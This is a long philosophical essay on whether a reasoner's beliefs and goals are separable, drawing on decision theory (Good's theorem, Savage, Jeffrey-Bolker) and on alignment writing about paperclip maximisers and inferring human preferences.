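Matolcsi's Oracle couldn't give useful advice without knowing what people care about. A reasoner with limited time and memory faces a similar problem in its own thinking, because it can't investigate everything and must leave most of the world unrepresented. Its goals are the obvious candidate for determining which questions it asks and which distinctions it draws.

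*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how severe the limits are by imagining a robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions. The robot's credence that two propositions are both true doesn't follow from its credence in each, so without further assumptions it has to store a credence for every combination of truth and falsehood among the 50. There are 2^50 of these, about 1.1 quadrillion, and it needs a utility for each as well. If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, about a million utilities are enough. If the value of each of those 20 doesn't depend on the others, it needs only 40.

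The robot can also store fewer credences. It can treat the temperature and the distance to the next charging station as unrelated, or store two numbers that describe a bell curve instead of a separate credence for every possible distance. But someone has to decide which differences are safe to ignore, and that depends on what the robot is for. For example, a robot can ignore the colour of front doors if its job is to deliver parcels, but not if its job is to paint the doors.

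Choosing which experiments to run raises the same problem. Yudkowsky admits in the Arbital entry that this choice "seems to invoke some ordering". The agent's goal can supply that ordering, as it did when the maximiser bent its alloy sample. Yudkowsky also holds that very different goals recommend much the same research. Decision theory offers a way to check this claim, because it assigns a value to information.

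### What a test is worth

Suppose a machine knows that exactly one of two sites holds ore worth 100, and it can dig at only one of them. It assigns credence 0.6 to the ore being at the first site and 0.4 to the second.

Expected value of digging without a test = 0.6 × 100 = 60

Expected value of digging after a perfect test = (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 100) = 100

The test is worth 40 to the machine, so it should pay up to that much. A machine that has no use for ore and nothing to gain from selling it should pay nothing, even though it would learn just as much from the test.

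In a case like this, a free test can't have a negative value, whatever the machine wants. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, and reports that Frank Ramsey also knew of it but never published it. The theorem concerns an agent that has to choose between several acts and can first learn the answer to some question for free. Its expected utility is at least as high if it learns the answer before choosing. The proof, which *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out in more detail, goes roughly like this:

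1. The agent has a credence Cr(E) in each possible answer E. Each act A has an expected utility given that answer, written EU(A given E).
2. An agent that chooses now has to take the same act whatever the answer is. The best it can do is the maximum, over all acts, of the sum of Cr(E) × EU(A given E).
3. An agent that learns first can take a different act for each answer. It can expect the sum of Cr(E) × the maximum of EU(A given E).
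4. For any answer, the best act given that answer is at least as good as the act the agent would have chosen without learning it. So the total in step 3 is at least as high as the total in step 2.

The two totals are equal only if the uninformed choice would still be among the best whatever the answer turned out to be.

The theorem is about what an agent can expect, and evidence can still mislead the agent. Suppose the only available test is right 80% of the time. There is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the ore is at the first site and the test points to the second, so the machine misses ore it would otherwise have found, and a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) that the test correctly sends it to the second site. The test is therefore worth 32 − 12 = 20. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because a result favouring the second site would make the two sites equally likely.

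Good's theorem makes Kornblith's point about toasters more precise. Any agent, whatever its goal, has a reason to be accurate about matters that could change its choices. But in the same calculation, the value of each piece of information depends on the agent's goal.

Pettigrew describes a version of the theorem, due to Graham Oddie, in which gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's credences and very often raises it. Questions could therefore be ranked by how much accuracy their answers would add, without mentioning goals, but the ranking would be strange. A common measure of error is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood.

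Expected error about the first site = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Expected error about a fair coin = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25

An agent that wanted only accuracy and treated all propositions alike would rather find out whether a coin behind the sofa landed heads than where the ore is. It could avoid this by giving some propositions more weight, but those weights would express what it considers important.

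### Ore for telescopes

Most agents with large ambitions would have some use for the ore. A machine that wants only a complete map of the stars could sell the ore and buy telescopes, so the test might be worth as much to it as to a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about science. He argues that a maximiser that predicts at least as well as its critics will study electromagnetism if doing so would lead to more paperclips, even though it has no curiosity. Anyone who expects it to neglect the subject, and so to fall behind more curious agents, is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the maximiser does.

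This argument is convincing for research with foreseeable uses, but less obviously right for research whose uses become clear only later. The maximiser could set aside some resources for undirected research because such research has often proved useful. But it can't calculate the value of every possible question, because each calculation takes time it could spend on something else. Deciding whether to do a calculation also takes time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that agents can save effort by following habits and plans, especially if they place some value on following them. A limited maximiser might likewise do better with a built-in taste for puzzles than by estimating the value of each one. That taste would work like a second goal, and part of the maximiser's skill at forming beliefs would depend on it. The maximiser would then be harder to divide into beliefs and a goal,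 though it would still aim to make paperclips.

The convergence also has limits. It is strongest for goals that an agent can always pursue further, like making paperclips or mapping stars. A machine that only wants to keep one lamp lit until morning needs little physics. Even agents with open-ended goals will diverge as their research becomes more specialised, with the paperclip maker studying wire and the star-mapper studying lenses. Two equally skilled reasoners could therefore know very different things. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since he defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning rather than as knowledge.

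### When free evidence does harm

The theorem supports running the ore test only if the test is free or cheap. If a perfect test costs 50, the machine can expect 50 after paying for it and 60 without it. Gathering information also takes time and attention, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should read every available book before making a minor decision.

Learning must also not make the outcomes worse. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. Reading a free plot summary would spoil the novel and leave them with the biography, so they do better to choose without it. They would enjoy the novel just as much whoever the villain is, as long as they don't know. An agent that cares about its own state of mind, like Kelly's film-goer, can therefore have a good reason to refuse evidence.

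Evidence can also do harm by changing what other people do. Suppose someone owns both sites and will sell either for 10, but will raise the price to 70 if they see that a buyer has tested the sites.

Expected profit without the test = 60 − 10 = 50

Expected profit with the test = 100 − 70 = 30

The machine should refuse the test, even though it is free and perfectly accurate. A philanthropist who wanted to use the ore to fund a hospital should refuse it for the same reason.

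*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a stranger case, in which the other person acts first. You can take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you'll take the white box, which you expect to contain $1 on average. If you do look, you'll conclude that she expected it and take the black box, which, before looking, you expect to contain only 50 cents on average. Causal decision theory evaluates acts by what they would bring about, and looking can't change what is already in the boxes. So under that theory you should avoid looking, even though the weather is irrelevant to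 the boxes.

The proof also relies on the agent's credences being single numbers. An agent with imprecise beliefs might instead have a credence spread between 0.4 and 0.6. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to such agents on the plausible existing accounts of how they should choose. Real people's beliefs are often imprecise, so the theorem fits them less well than an idealised machine.

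### Counting windows

A question can be worth so much that an agent ought to ignore good evidence about everything else. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, thinks this creates a conflict within epistemology. She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station in New York to count the windows of the Chrysler Building, which takes an hour of concentration. During that hour, the crowd and her own memories provide excellent evidence about countless other matters, but she has to ignore it to get the count right. Two plausible norms apply to her:

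- If you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.
- If you have excellent evidence for something, you are permitted to form the belief that it is true.

The first is a norm of inquiry (also called "zetetic", from a Greek verb for seeking), a standard for which questions to pursue and how. It forbids her to draw conclusions about the crowd, because she would lose count, while the second norm permits her to draw them. Friedman argues that both are epistemic norms, so epistemology both permits and forbids the same belief. The conflict arises because humans can't count and draw conclusions at once, though Friedman grants that a creature with far greater powers of attention could.

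An obvious answer is that the first norm is practical, like a rule against daydreaming at the wheel. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* defends a similar view, that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic. Friedman objects that these norms tell people how to get knowledge, and that epistemology has no good reason to care about the moment someone forms a belief but not about the effort leading up to it. She would rather give up the blanket permission to believe whatever the evidence supports, though she acknowledges that this has awkward consequences. Suppose someone who ought to be working out their share of a dinner bill overhears that a person at the next table had 28 guests for Thanksgiving. The diner now knows this, but on Friedman's view was not epistemically permitted to learn it.

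Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, avoids the conflict by separating what to believe from what to take a stance on. On this account, excellent evidence requires belief only from someone who takes some attitude to the matter, so a diner who ignores the next table satisfies both norms. A diner who listens may be wrong to form the belief, but not wrong to have it. Haziza compares this diner to a student who breaks the rules by taking a photograph with a phone during an exam but does nothing wrong by having the photograph afterwards. If the diner thinks about the 28 guests again on the way home, the evidence still supports the belief.

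Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (*In Defense of Clutter*, 2022) suggest that the mistake may happen before any belief exists. Before the window-counter concludes that more people are leaving the station than entering it, she has wondered about it and looked at the doors. Forming the belief may then take hardly any attention. They think that if there is a norm against filling one's mind with useless information, it governs which questions to ask. Once someone is wondering whether a neighbour will take an umbrella to work, they may answer as the evidence indicates, even if the answer serves none of their interests.

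Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, points out that the same thing happens with practical decisions. A lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a current and goes straight to the nearest, though a longer look would have shown that another was in more danger. She was right to decide quickly, but she ought to have saved the swimmer in more danger first. These verdicts are compatible because one is about how she decided and the other is about what she decided. Thorstad thinks norms for inquiry and norms for belief are related in the same way.

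These replies seem right, and they fit Pettigrew's suggestion that whether and how to inquire is a choice like any other. Someone who smells smoke coming from the station should stop counting windows, even if she still wants to know how many there are. Under Friedman's norm of inquiry, as stated, she should carry on. We get the right answer by comparing the value of the count with the value of finding out about the smoke. That comparison depends on her goals, although whether smoke is evidence of fire does not.

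So Difference still holds, but which beliefs an agent has will depend heavily on its goals. A pickpocket who spent the same hour outside the station would learn which commuters keep wallets in their back pockets, but not how many windows the building has. The pickpocket and the window-counter could end up with these different beliefs without either misjudging any evidence.

### Meat or dairy

Goals might affect how people divide up the world as well as what they know about it. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her feelings, conscious thoughts and choices are now those of a secular person. But she still counts days from sunset, treats Shabbat as separate from the rest of the week, and asks herself at lunchtime whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked herself "spicy or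 mild?" instead, she might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values the religious life she has rejected.

The argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which acts lead to reward. The agent needs a state space, a division of the world into possible situations and acts, like the board positions and moves in noughts and crosses. Aronowitz thinks that for some machines, but not for people, it is right to identify the agent's values with its rewards and treat the state space as mere description.

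Imagine three machines that work in hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their height and length. Another finds its way out and needs only a floor plan. A third clears the paths and needs to know where the obstacles are and how heavy they are. A designer could choose a map for each by calculating:

Value of a map = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

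Anyone who saw the three maps could guess which machine used each one. But the designer chose the goals first and derived the maps from them, so Aronowitz accepts that the maps merely reflect the machines' values.

Human state spaces have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches a tendency in French to use a new verb at that point. Personal history probably matters too. Redrawing every distinction whenever a person's values changed would be slow and risky, so old distinctions are likely to persist. They would then carry information about the person's values that nobody could recover from their current rewards. Aronowitz argues that the best explanation is that such distinctions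 are part of what the person values.

Aronowitz knows of no experiments on whether past values persist in this way. Even if they do, they may persist only as habits. The French speakers' way of dividing events also has an understandable history and doesn't follow from their current rewards, but it would be odd to conclude that they care more about people turning corners.

A bigger problem is that a state space can show what an agent's choices depend on without showing which outcome it prefers. Someone who wanted to break the dietary laws as often as possible would also ask "meat or dairy?" at lunch, just as a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser could use the same map of a warehouse. So Masha's question can't by itself contain a preference for keeping meat and dairy apart. Offering her a cheeseburger would be a better test. If she eats it without reluctance, and would happily stop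 asking the question if stopping took no effort, the question seems to be a habit left over from her old values.

Aronowitz could answer that caring partly consists of noticing. In another example, Hamza always picks the option that seems to help birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing but never considers whether the glass has a visible coating, though he knows that coatings protect birds better. If he consistently overlooks such things, we can fairly doubt how much he cares about birds. But this shows only that caring requires drawing certain distinctions, while Masha's case depends on the converse, that drawing them is a way of caring.

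Aronowitz's example of Zaid comes closer. Zaid has no interest in birds, but he picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better to have coherent values, but isn't sure that this verdict is intuitive. It seems less intuitive if the brother hunts birds, since Zaid could learn many of the same distinctions from a hunter.

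### A new goal and an old map

Suppose an engineer changes the hedge-trimming machine's goal to clearing the paths. Its beliefs will still cover the height of every hedge, but not the weight of anything it has to lift. Separability holds in a literal sense, because the engineer changed the goal without changing any belief, but the beliefs still reflect the old goal. The boundary between beliefs and goals is much harder to find in people, because no designer derived the distinctions they draw from their goals, and the two have shaped each other for years. If Aronowitz is right about Masha, people have no clean boundary between them.

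A reasoner's goals affect what it represents, which is more of a problem for the claim that its beliefs and goals are separate than for the claim that they are different kinds of thing. Suppose a hedge-trimming robot has a map of a garden. The map can be wrong about a hedge's height, and measuring the hedge would reveal the error, but no measurement would show that the hedge ought to be shorter. If the map leaves out obstacles, it is incomplete but says nothing false about them. The robot's goals can therefore determine what the map includes without making any of it true.

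The threat to Independence is weaker still. Once the trimmer has its new goal, it has a reason to weigh the obstacles, by Good's theorem, as long as doing so doesn't take too many resources. Some goals might require a map that no limited agent could store or use. Arbital's example is wanting a particular numerical digest of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. But the strong form of orthogonality already makes an exception for goals too hard for anyone to pursue.

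A more serious possibility is that learning to represent something in detail creates pressure to care about it, as Aronowitz suggests in Zaid's case. A capable paperclip maximiser would need to understand people well enough to predict them, including what hurts them. If drawing those distinctions gave it a reason to care about people, learning more might gradually change its goal, even without replacing all its basic concepts. But it would draw the distinctions because they help it make paperclips, so its map of people would be like the trimmer's map of hedges, which on Aronowitz's own account merely reflects a goal. Aronowitz also says that the argument depends on computational limits and doesn't apply to ideal agents, so it gives little reason to expect a change of goal in the most capable agents. Human experience doesn't offer much support either, since a good con artist can understand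 what each victim fears and still rob them for years.

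## Whether behaviour reveals beliefs and goals separately

A con artist who abandons a promising scheme may think arrest is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread prison more than most people do. Anyone who saw only the decision to quit would have trouble telling which. Economists have long tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices anyway, partly because this should identify the beliefs people actually act on. But if the same choices always fit several pairs of beliefs and goals, behaviour can't be used to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals, and perhaps there is no boundary between them.

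### Two people with umbrellas

Ann is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and her credence in rain is 1/2. Taking it is worth 6 to her if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry.

Ann's expected utility of taking it = (1/2 × 6) + (1/2 × 4) = 5

Ann's expected utility of leaving it = (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 8) = 4

Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, so his credence in rain is 2/3. But what happens in the rain matters half as much to him as it does to Ann.

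Ben's expected utility of taking it = (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 4) ≈ 3.33

Ben's expected utility of leaving it = (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 8) ≈ 2.67

Ann and Ben both take the umbrella. They would also agree about any other choice whose results depend on the weather, because Ben's expected utility for each option is two thirds of Ann's.

Taylor uses a construction like this to argue that beliefs and values are "dual", meaning that one can move complexity from either to the other. In its general form, an observer picks any positive factor *a* for each state of the world and makes two changes:

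New credence in a state = *a* × old credence, rescaled so that the credences add up to 1

New utility of anything in that state = old utility / *a*

Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so the factor cancels. An observer who chose 99 as the factor for rain could say both that Ann has a credence of 0.99 in rain and that rainy days matter a ninety-ninth as much to her. Taylor adds that one could even describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about how much utility each action would bring.

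The trade is limited because a positive factor never reverses a preference between two outcomes in the same state. Ann and Ben, for example, both prefer having an umbrella when it rains. The paperclip maximiser that used the new alloy at a credence of 0.4 would have made the same choice at a credence of 0.8 if it valued each paperclip a sixth as much in worlds where the alloy was sound, but no choice of positive factors makes it a paperclip minimiser.

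### Betting on an operation

Ben's utilities depend on the weather, which the best-known method of inferring credences from choices doesn't allow for. Leonard Savage set out that method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, Savage concludes that they consider rain more likely. This works only if the prize is worth as much to them in the rain as in the dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two axioms meant to help. Under the first, learning which state of the world is actual must not change how a person ranks outcomes. Under the second, changing the size of the prize must not change which event they would rather bet on.

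Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, shows that these axioms aren't enough, using a case that the economist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and she has a decision theorist offer him bets on the result. He thinks her chance of survival is 1/2. But if she died, he would enjoy everything less, and money would be worth half as much to him. A dollar won if she survives is therefore worth twice as much to him as a dollar won if she dies, and Savage's method assigns him a credence of 2/3 in her survival. If he would be so devastated by her death that money meant nothing to him, the method would assign him a credence of 1.

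His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms in both cases. Baccelli argues that an unstated assumption excludes such cases, namely that the correct utility function is the one that does not depend on the state. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead let utility depend on the event. They find that choices then fit more than one set of probabilities, and offer a separate economic reason for selecting one.

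Sometimes the bets do show signs of a problem. Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that *x* dollars would be worth only the square root of *x* to him. He also thinks there is a 10% chance she will survive and go home the same day.

| Prize | Value of betting that she goes home the same day | Value of betting that she dies |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
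| $9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

He seems to consider going home more likely than death when the prize is larger, but less likely when it is smaller. This violates the second axiom, so the decision theorist at least knows that something is wrong.

Savage told Aumann to describe the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and she is alive" or "$50 and she is dead". But Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. One such assignment gives Mr Smith "$50 and she is alive" if the operation kills her, and it is hard to see how anyone could prefer or reject that option.

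Karni and Schmeidler's better solution is to ask Mr Smith extra questions. He compares "$50 and the operation has succeeded" with "$50 and the operation has failed", along with lotteries over such outcomes with stated probabilities, so his own opinion of her chances doesn't matter. His answers show that a dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and 1/2 if she dies. His bets show that a dollar on her survival is worth 1/2 and a dollar on her death 1/4. Dividing the second pair of numbers by the first gives his credences, 1/2 and 1/2. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves a more general version, which requires his answers and his bets to agree within each state.

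But nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between his wife's certain survival and her certain death, so the extra preferences aren't choices, even hypothetical ones. Baccelli argues that every complete solution will need something similar. If that is right, beliefs can't be inferred from choices alone, as the programme set out to do.

### Watching them learn

It might seem that Ann and Ben's responses to evidence would eventually reveal how they differ. Suppose a forecaster predicts dry weather, which she does on 20% of days that turn out wet and 80% of days that stay dry. Conditionalising on this forecast lowers Ann's credence in rain from 1/2 to 1/5, and Ben's from 2/3 to 1/3.

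| | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1/5 × 6) + (4/5 × 4) = 4.4 | (1/5 × 0) + (4/5 × 8) = 6.4 |
| Ben | (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 4) ≈ 3.67 | (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 8) ≈ 5.33 |

Both now leave the umbrella at home, and the ratio between the two options is again the same for each of them. Conditionalisation multiplies both people's odds on rain by the same factor, so Ben's extra factor of two remains and his halved utilities still cancel it. Further forecasts therefore wouldn't help separate their beliefs from their goals.

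Economists have also tried to separate beliefs from goals using the choices a person would make if their credences were different, for example after learning something. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind devised one such system, but according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

Ann and Ben would behave differently if they could control the weather. When carrying an umbrella, Ann would prefer rain (6 against 4), while Ben would prefer dry weather (4 against 3). The economist Jacques Drèze pioneered the use of people's power over events to identify their beliefs, but this doesn't work for Mr Smith, who can't affect the operation. Even if Ann and Ben had a rain-making button, an observer could insist that everything matters half as much to Ben on days when it would have rained by itself.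 Ben would then press the button exactly when Ann did. This concern is contrived, but it is consistent with everything Ben does.

### Turning the arrows

Savage gives beliefs and desires different objects, since people have beliefs about states and desires for outcomes. Richard Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, also developed a decision theory in which both attach to propositions. "It will rain" has a probability and a desirability, and so does "I take my umbrella". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains desirability as news value, or how pleased someone would be to learn that the proposition was true. It is an average over the different ways the proposition could be true:

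Desirability of *p* = sum, over each way *p* could be true, of (desirability of that way) × (its probability given *p*)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences fit this description if they meet certain conditions. They have to be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must cover propositions that one can always divide further, for example by adding how a coin would land. There are two less familiar conditions:

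- *Averaging.* If *p* and *q* can't both be true, then "*p* or *q*" is neither better than both nor worse than both.
- *Impartiality.* Suppose someone is indifferent between two incompatible propositions *p* and *q*, and also between "*p* or *r*" and "*q* or *r*", where *r* is incompatible with both and better than either. They must consider *p* and *q* equally probable, since otherwise one of the disjunctions would offer a better chance of *r*. So they should stay indifferent when any other such proposition replaces *r*.

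Jeffrey conceded that Impartiality was less appealing than Averaging, and wrote that it "is there because we need it".

Even these conditions don't fix a person's probabilities. Write P for probability and V for desirability, on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has a desirability of 0. Then for a range of values of a number λ, the following pair fits the same preferences:

P_λ(*x*) = P(*x*) × (1 + λV(*x*))

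V_λ(*x*) = V(*x*) × (1 + λ) / (1 + λV(*x*))

λ must lie between −1/*s* and −1/*i*, where *s* and *i* are the upper and lower limits of the person's desirabilities. This prevents any probability from becoming negative.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example that shows how strange the new pair can be. A traveller has to go left or right. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller considers the worlds equally likely and doesn't yet know which path to take. Here is the effect of setting λ to 0.5:

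| | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Left, to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −1 |
| Right, to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.6 |
| Right, to the bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −3 |

The desirability of going left rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, and that of going right falls from −0.25 to about −0.43, so the traveller goes left on either description. But on the new description, the traveller thinks arriving at the city is three times as likely as meeting the bandits. Going left is now also evidence that the city exists, because the probability that it exists is 2/3 given a left turn and 2/7 given a right turn.

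Demski pictures this kind of change as a rotation. Each proposition is an arrow from a common point, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its probability times its desirability as the height. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, so people prefer propositions with steeper arrows. If *p* and *q* are incompatible, laying their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "*p* or *q*". Rotating the whole drawing keeps the arrows in the same order of steepness, as long as none passes the vertical, but it changes their horizontal distances and therefore the probabilities. The formula above slants and stretches the arrows instead, with the same result once the scales are reset.

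The ambiguity disappears only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because λ then has to be 0. A paperclip maximiser can't have fewer than zero paperclips, so its desirabilities have a lower limit and the ambiguity remains. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions on such a domain are identical if they agree about which propositions are more likely than others. So any two different probability functions that fit the same preferences must rank at least one pair of propositions differently, and not just differ in how likely they make each proposition.

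James Joyce accepts this, because he thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preference to settle what someone believes. He showed that adding a separate relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms is enough to fix the probabilities. Richard Bradley got the same result by also giving the person preferences about "if... then" propositions.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues from Jeffrey's theory that an agent may have no utility function over complete worlds. People can't imagine a complete world, because they can always add another detail, but they can still compare "I go left" with "I go right". The value of going left is already an average over the places the path might lead, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. On this view, the agent needn't have a separate set of goals that doesn't depend on its beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy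 replies that Jeffrey's framework leaves out too much to replace utility functions, because it doesn't explain what language an agent forms its propositions in or how observations should change their desirability.

### A man who gets soaked

Ann, Ben and the traveller all maximise expected utility, which real people often fail to do. A man who gets soaked may have wanted to stay dry but forgotten his umbrella, or he may like getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational that person is. The question matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. Such systems usually assume that people choose optimally apart from random errors, but many human errors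 are systematic.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases and false beliefs. They let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that further watching can't help. Any reward function whatever then fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

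- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These look like the sort of explanation that Occam's razor ought to eliminate. But it favours them, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair:

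1. Anyone who has a pair can easily work out the behaviour from it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three pairs above, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes little more than two minus signs. A sensible account of someone is therefore about as simple as its opposite, on which they want the reverse of everything and plan as badly as possible.
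4. A sensible account is probably more complex than the three simple ones, because it has to specify the person's biases.

The last step is only a conjecture. In one experiment mentioned in the paper, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong that effect is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other steps depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, much as Solomonoff's prior depends on its reference machine, but they are otherwise hard to dispute. The third step would cause trouble even without the fourth, because a helper that can't distinguish a wish from its opposite is of little use.

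Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rationality that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let a machine infer the rest from data. They point to a promising start in work where a system first treats people as nearly rational, then adjusts its model of their planning to fit their systematic mistakes.

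### Breaking the tie

There can still be a fact about what someone believes when their behaviour doesn't reveal it. Mr Smith has a credence of 1/2 in his wife's survival, even though his bets don't show it. Some arguments conclude that a person really has a certain probability and utility function because those functions fit the person's preferences. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that several philosophers object to this inference, because being representable in a certain way is different from being that way. By the same reasoning, it can be determinate whether Ann has Ben's credence or her own, even though his numbers also fit her choices.

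Mrs Smith could ask her husband. He might lie to comfort her, but his answer would be a kind of evidence that his bets can't supply. An engineer could look inside a machine. The maximiser might store the number 0.4 in one place, revise it whenever a sample snaps and print it in its reports, while a different component counts paperclips. The engineer could overwrite the number and see what changed, as researchers have begun to do with the beliefs of trained models. The engineer would still have to assume that the number that responds to snapped samples is the credence, but this seems a modest assumption, since responding to evidence is a large part of what distinguishes a belief from a goal. Difference therefore helps to establish Separability in machines built this way.

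The evidence Ann has seen could also help an observer separate her beliefs from her goals. Suppose she has watched the weather for years, and it rains on half of all mornings that look like this one. If she had learned from that record, her credence in rain would be 1/2, so a credence of 2/3 would need some further explanation. Similarly, the traveller has no reason to think that turning left makes a golden city more likely to exist. In both cases, the observer separates beliefs from goals by assuming that the agent follows ordinary epistemic norms. This method doesn't work where there is no record, as with the iron beyond the cosmic horizon, which is why Dai could treat priors as degrees of caring.

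One could also prefer the simpler pair of beliefs and goals. A maximiser that counts paperclips is a better explanation than one that discounts them by five sixths whenever a certain alloy is sound. This preference is reasonable if one already has reason to think the machine's goal is simple. It would mislead Mrs Smith, because on the simplest account of her husband's bets, money matters equally to him whether she lives or dies. Baccelli notes that economists who study insurance routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health.

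Simplicity might even count against attributing separate beliefs and goals to humans. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, observes that the usual model has to add a correction for every bias, such as people's tendency to dismiss evidence from political opponents. It proposes that human beliefs and values are entangled from the start, and that people separate them only locally and with effort. This fits everyday experience, but the post offers no data. To count as simpler, a theory that treats beliefs and values as entangled would also have to predict which biases people have.

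### From duality to orthogonality

Taylor uses the trade between probability and utility to argue against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The strong form is unlikely to be true of beliefs, because an intelligent agent can't believe just anything. Since beliefs and values are dual, in Taylor's view, it is unlikely to be true of values either. Taylor considers this weaker than a companion argument that only very intelligent agents come close to having the credences and utilities of decision theory.

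The modest rating seems right. When the forecast arrived, Ann and Ben both changed their credences but not their utilities. The trade affects only the factor that each of them started with, and learning doesn't change that factor. So although intelligence improves an agent's beliefs, the trade doesn't make this a reason to think that intelligence also changes the agent's values. Taylor anticipates the objection that only some components of belief change on reflection, and doubts that beliefs divide so neatly into those that change and those that don't. But the support for that doubt comes from logical induction, so duality adds little to the argument.

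The trade also leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. The paperclip maximiser prefers more paperclips to fewer on every description that makes it an expected utility maximiser with a positive factor for each state. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal can describe it as a minimiser, but only by also describing it as the worst possible planner, which is not an example of intelligence changing a goal. Someone who only wants to predict the machine doesn't need to know which description is correct, because they all imply the same behaviour.

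Separating people's beliefs from their goals does matter to someone who wants to help them. Suppose a household robot knows that the chance of rain is 1/2 and packs people's bags according to their utilities and its own credences. For Ann, taking an umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the robot packs it. For Ben, the figures are 3.5 and 4, so the robot leaves it at home. Ann and Ben have always made identical choices, so a robot that had only watched them couldn't tell whose bag should have the umbrella.

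## Whether a goal can be a belief about what is good

The household robot packed Ann's umbrella because she wanted dry clothes, and it took that preference as given. No forecast could show that she was wrong to have it. But people argue about what is worth wanting, and they sometimes change their minds. If wanting something is a way of believing that it is good, evidence and argument could correct an agent's goals as well as its forecasts.

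The most direct route from good reasoning to good goals has three steps:

1. An agent that reasons well enough will form true beliefs about what is good.
2. Those beliefs will motivate it.
3. The new motivation will prevail over the goals it already had.

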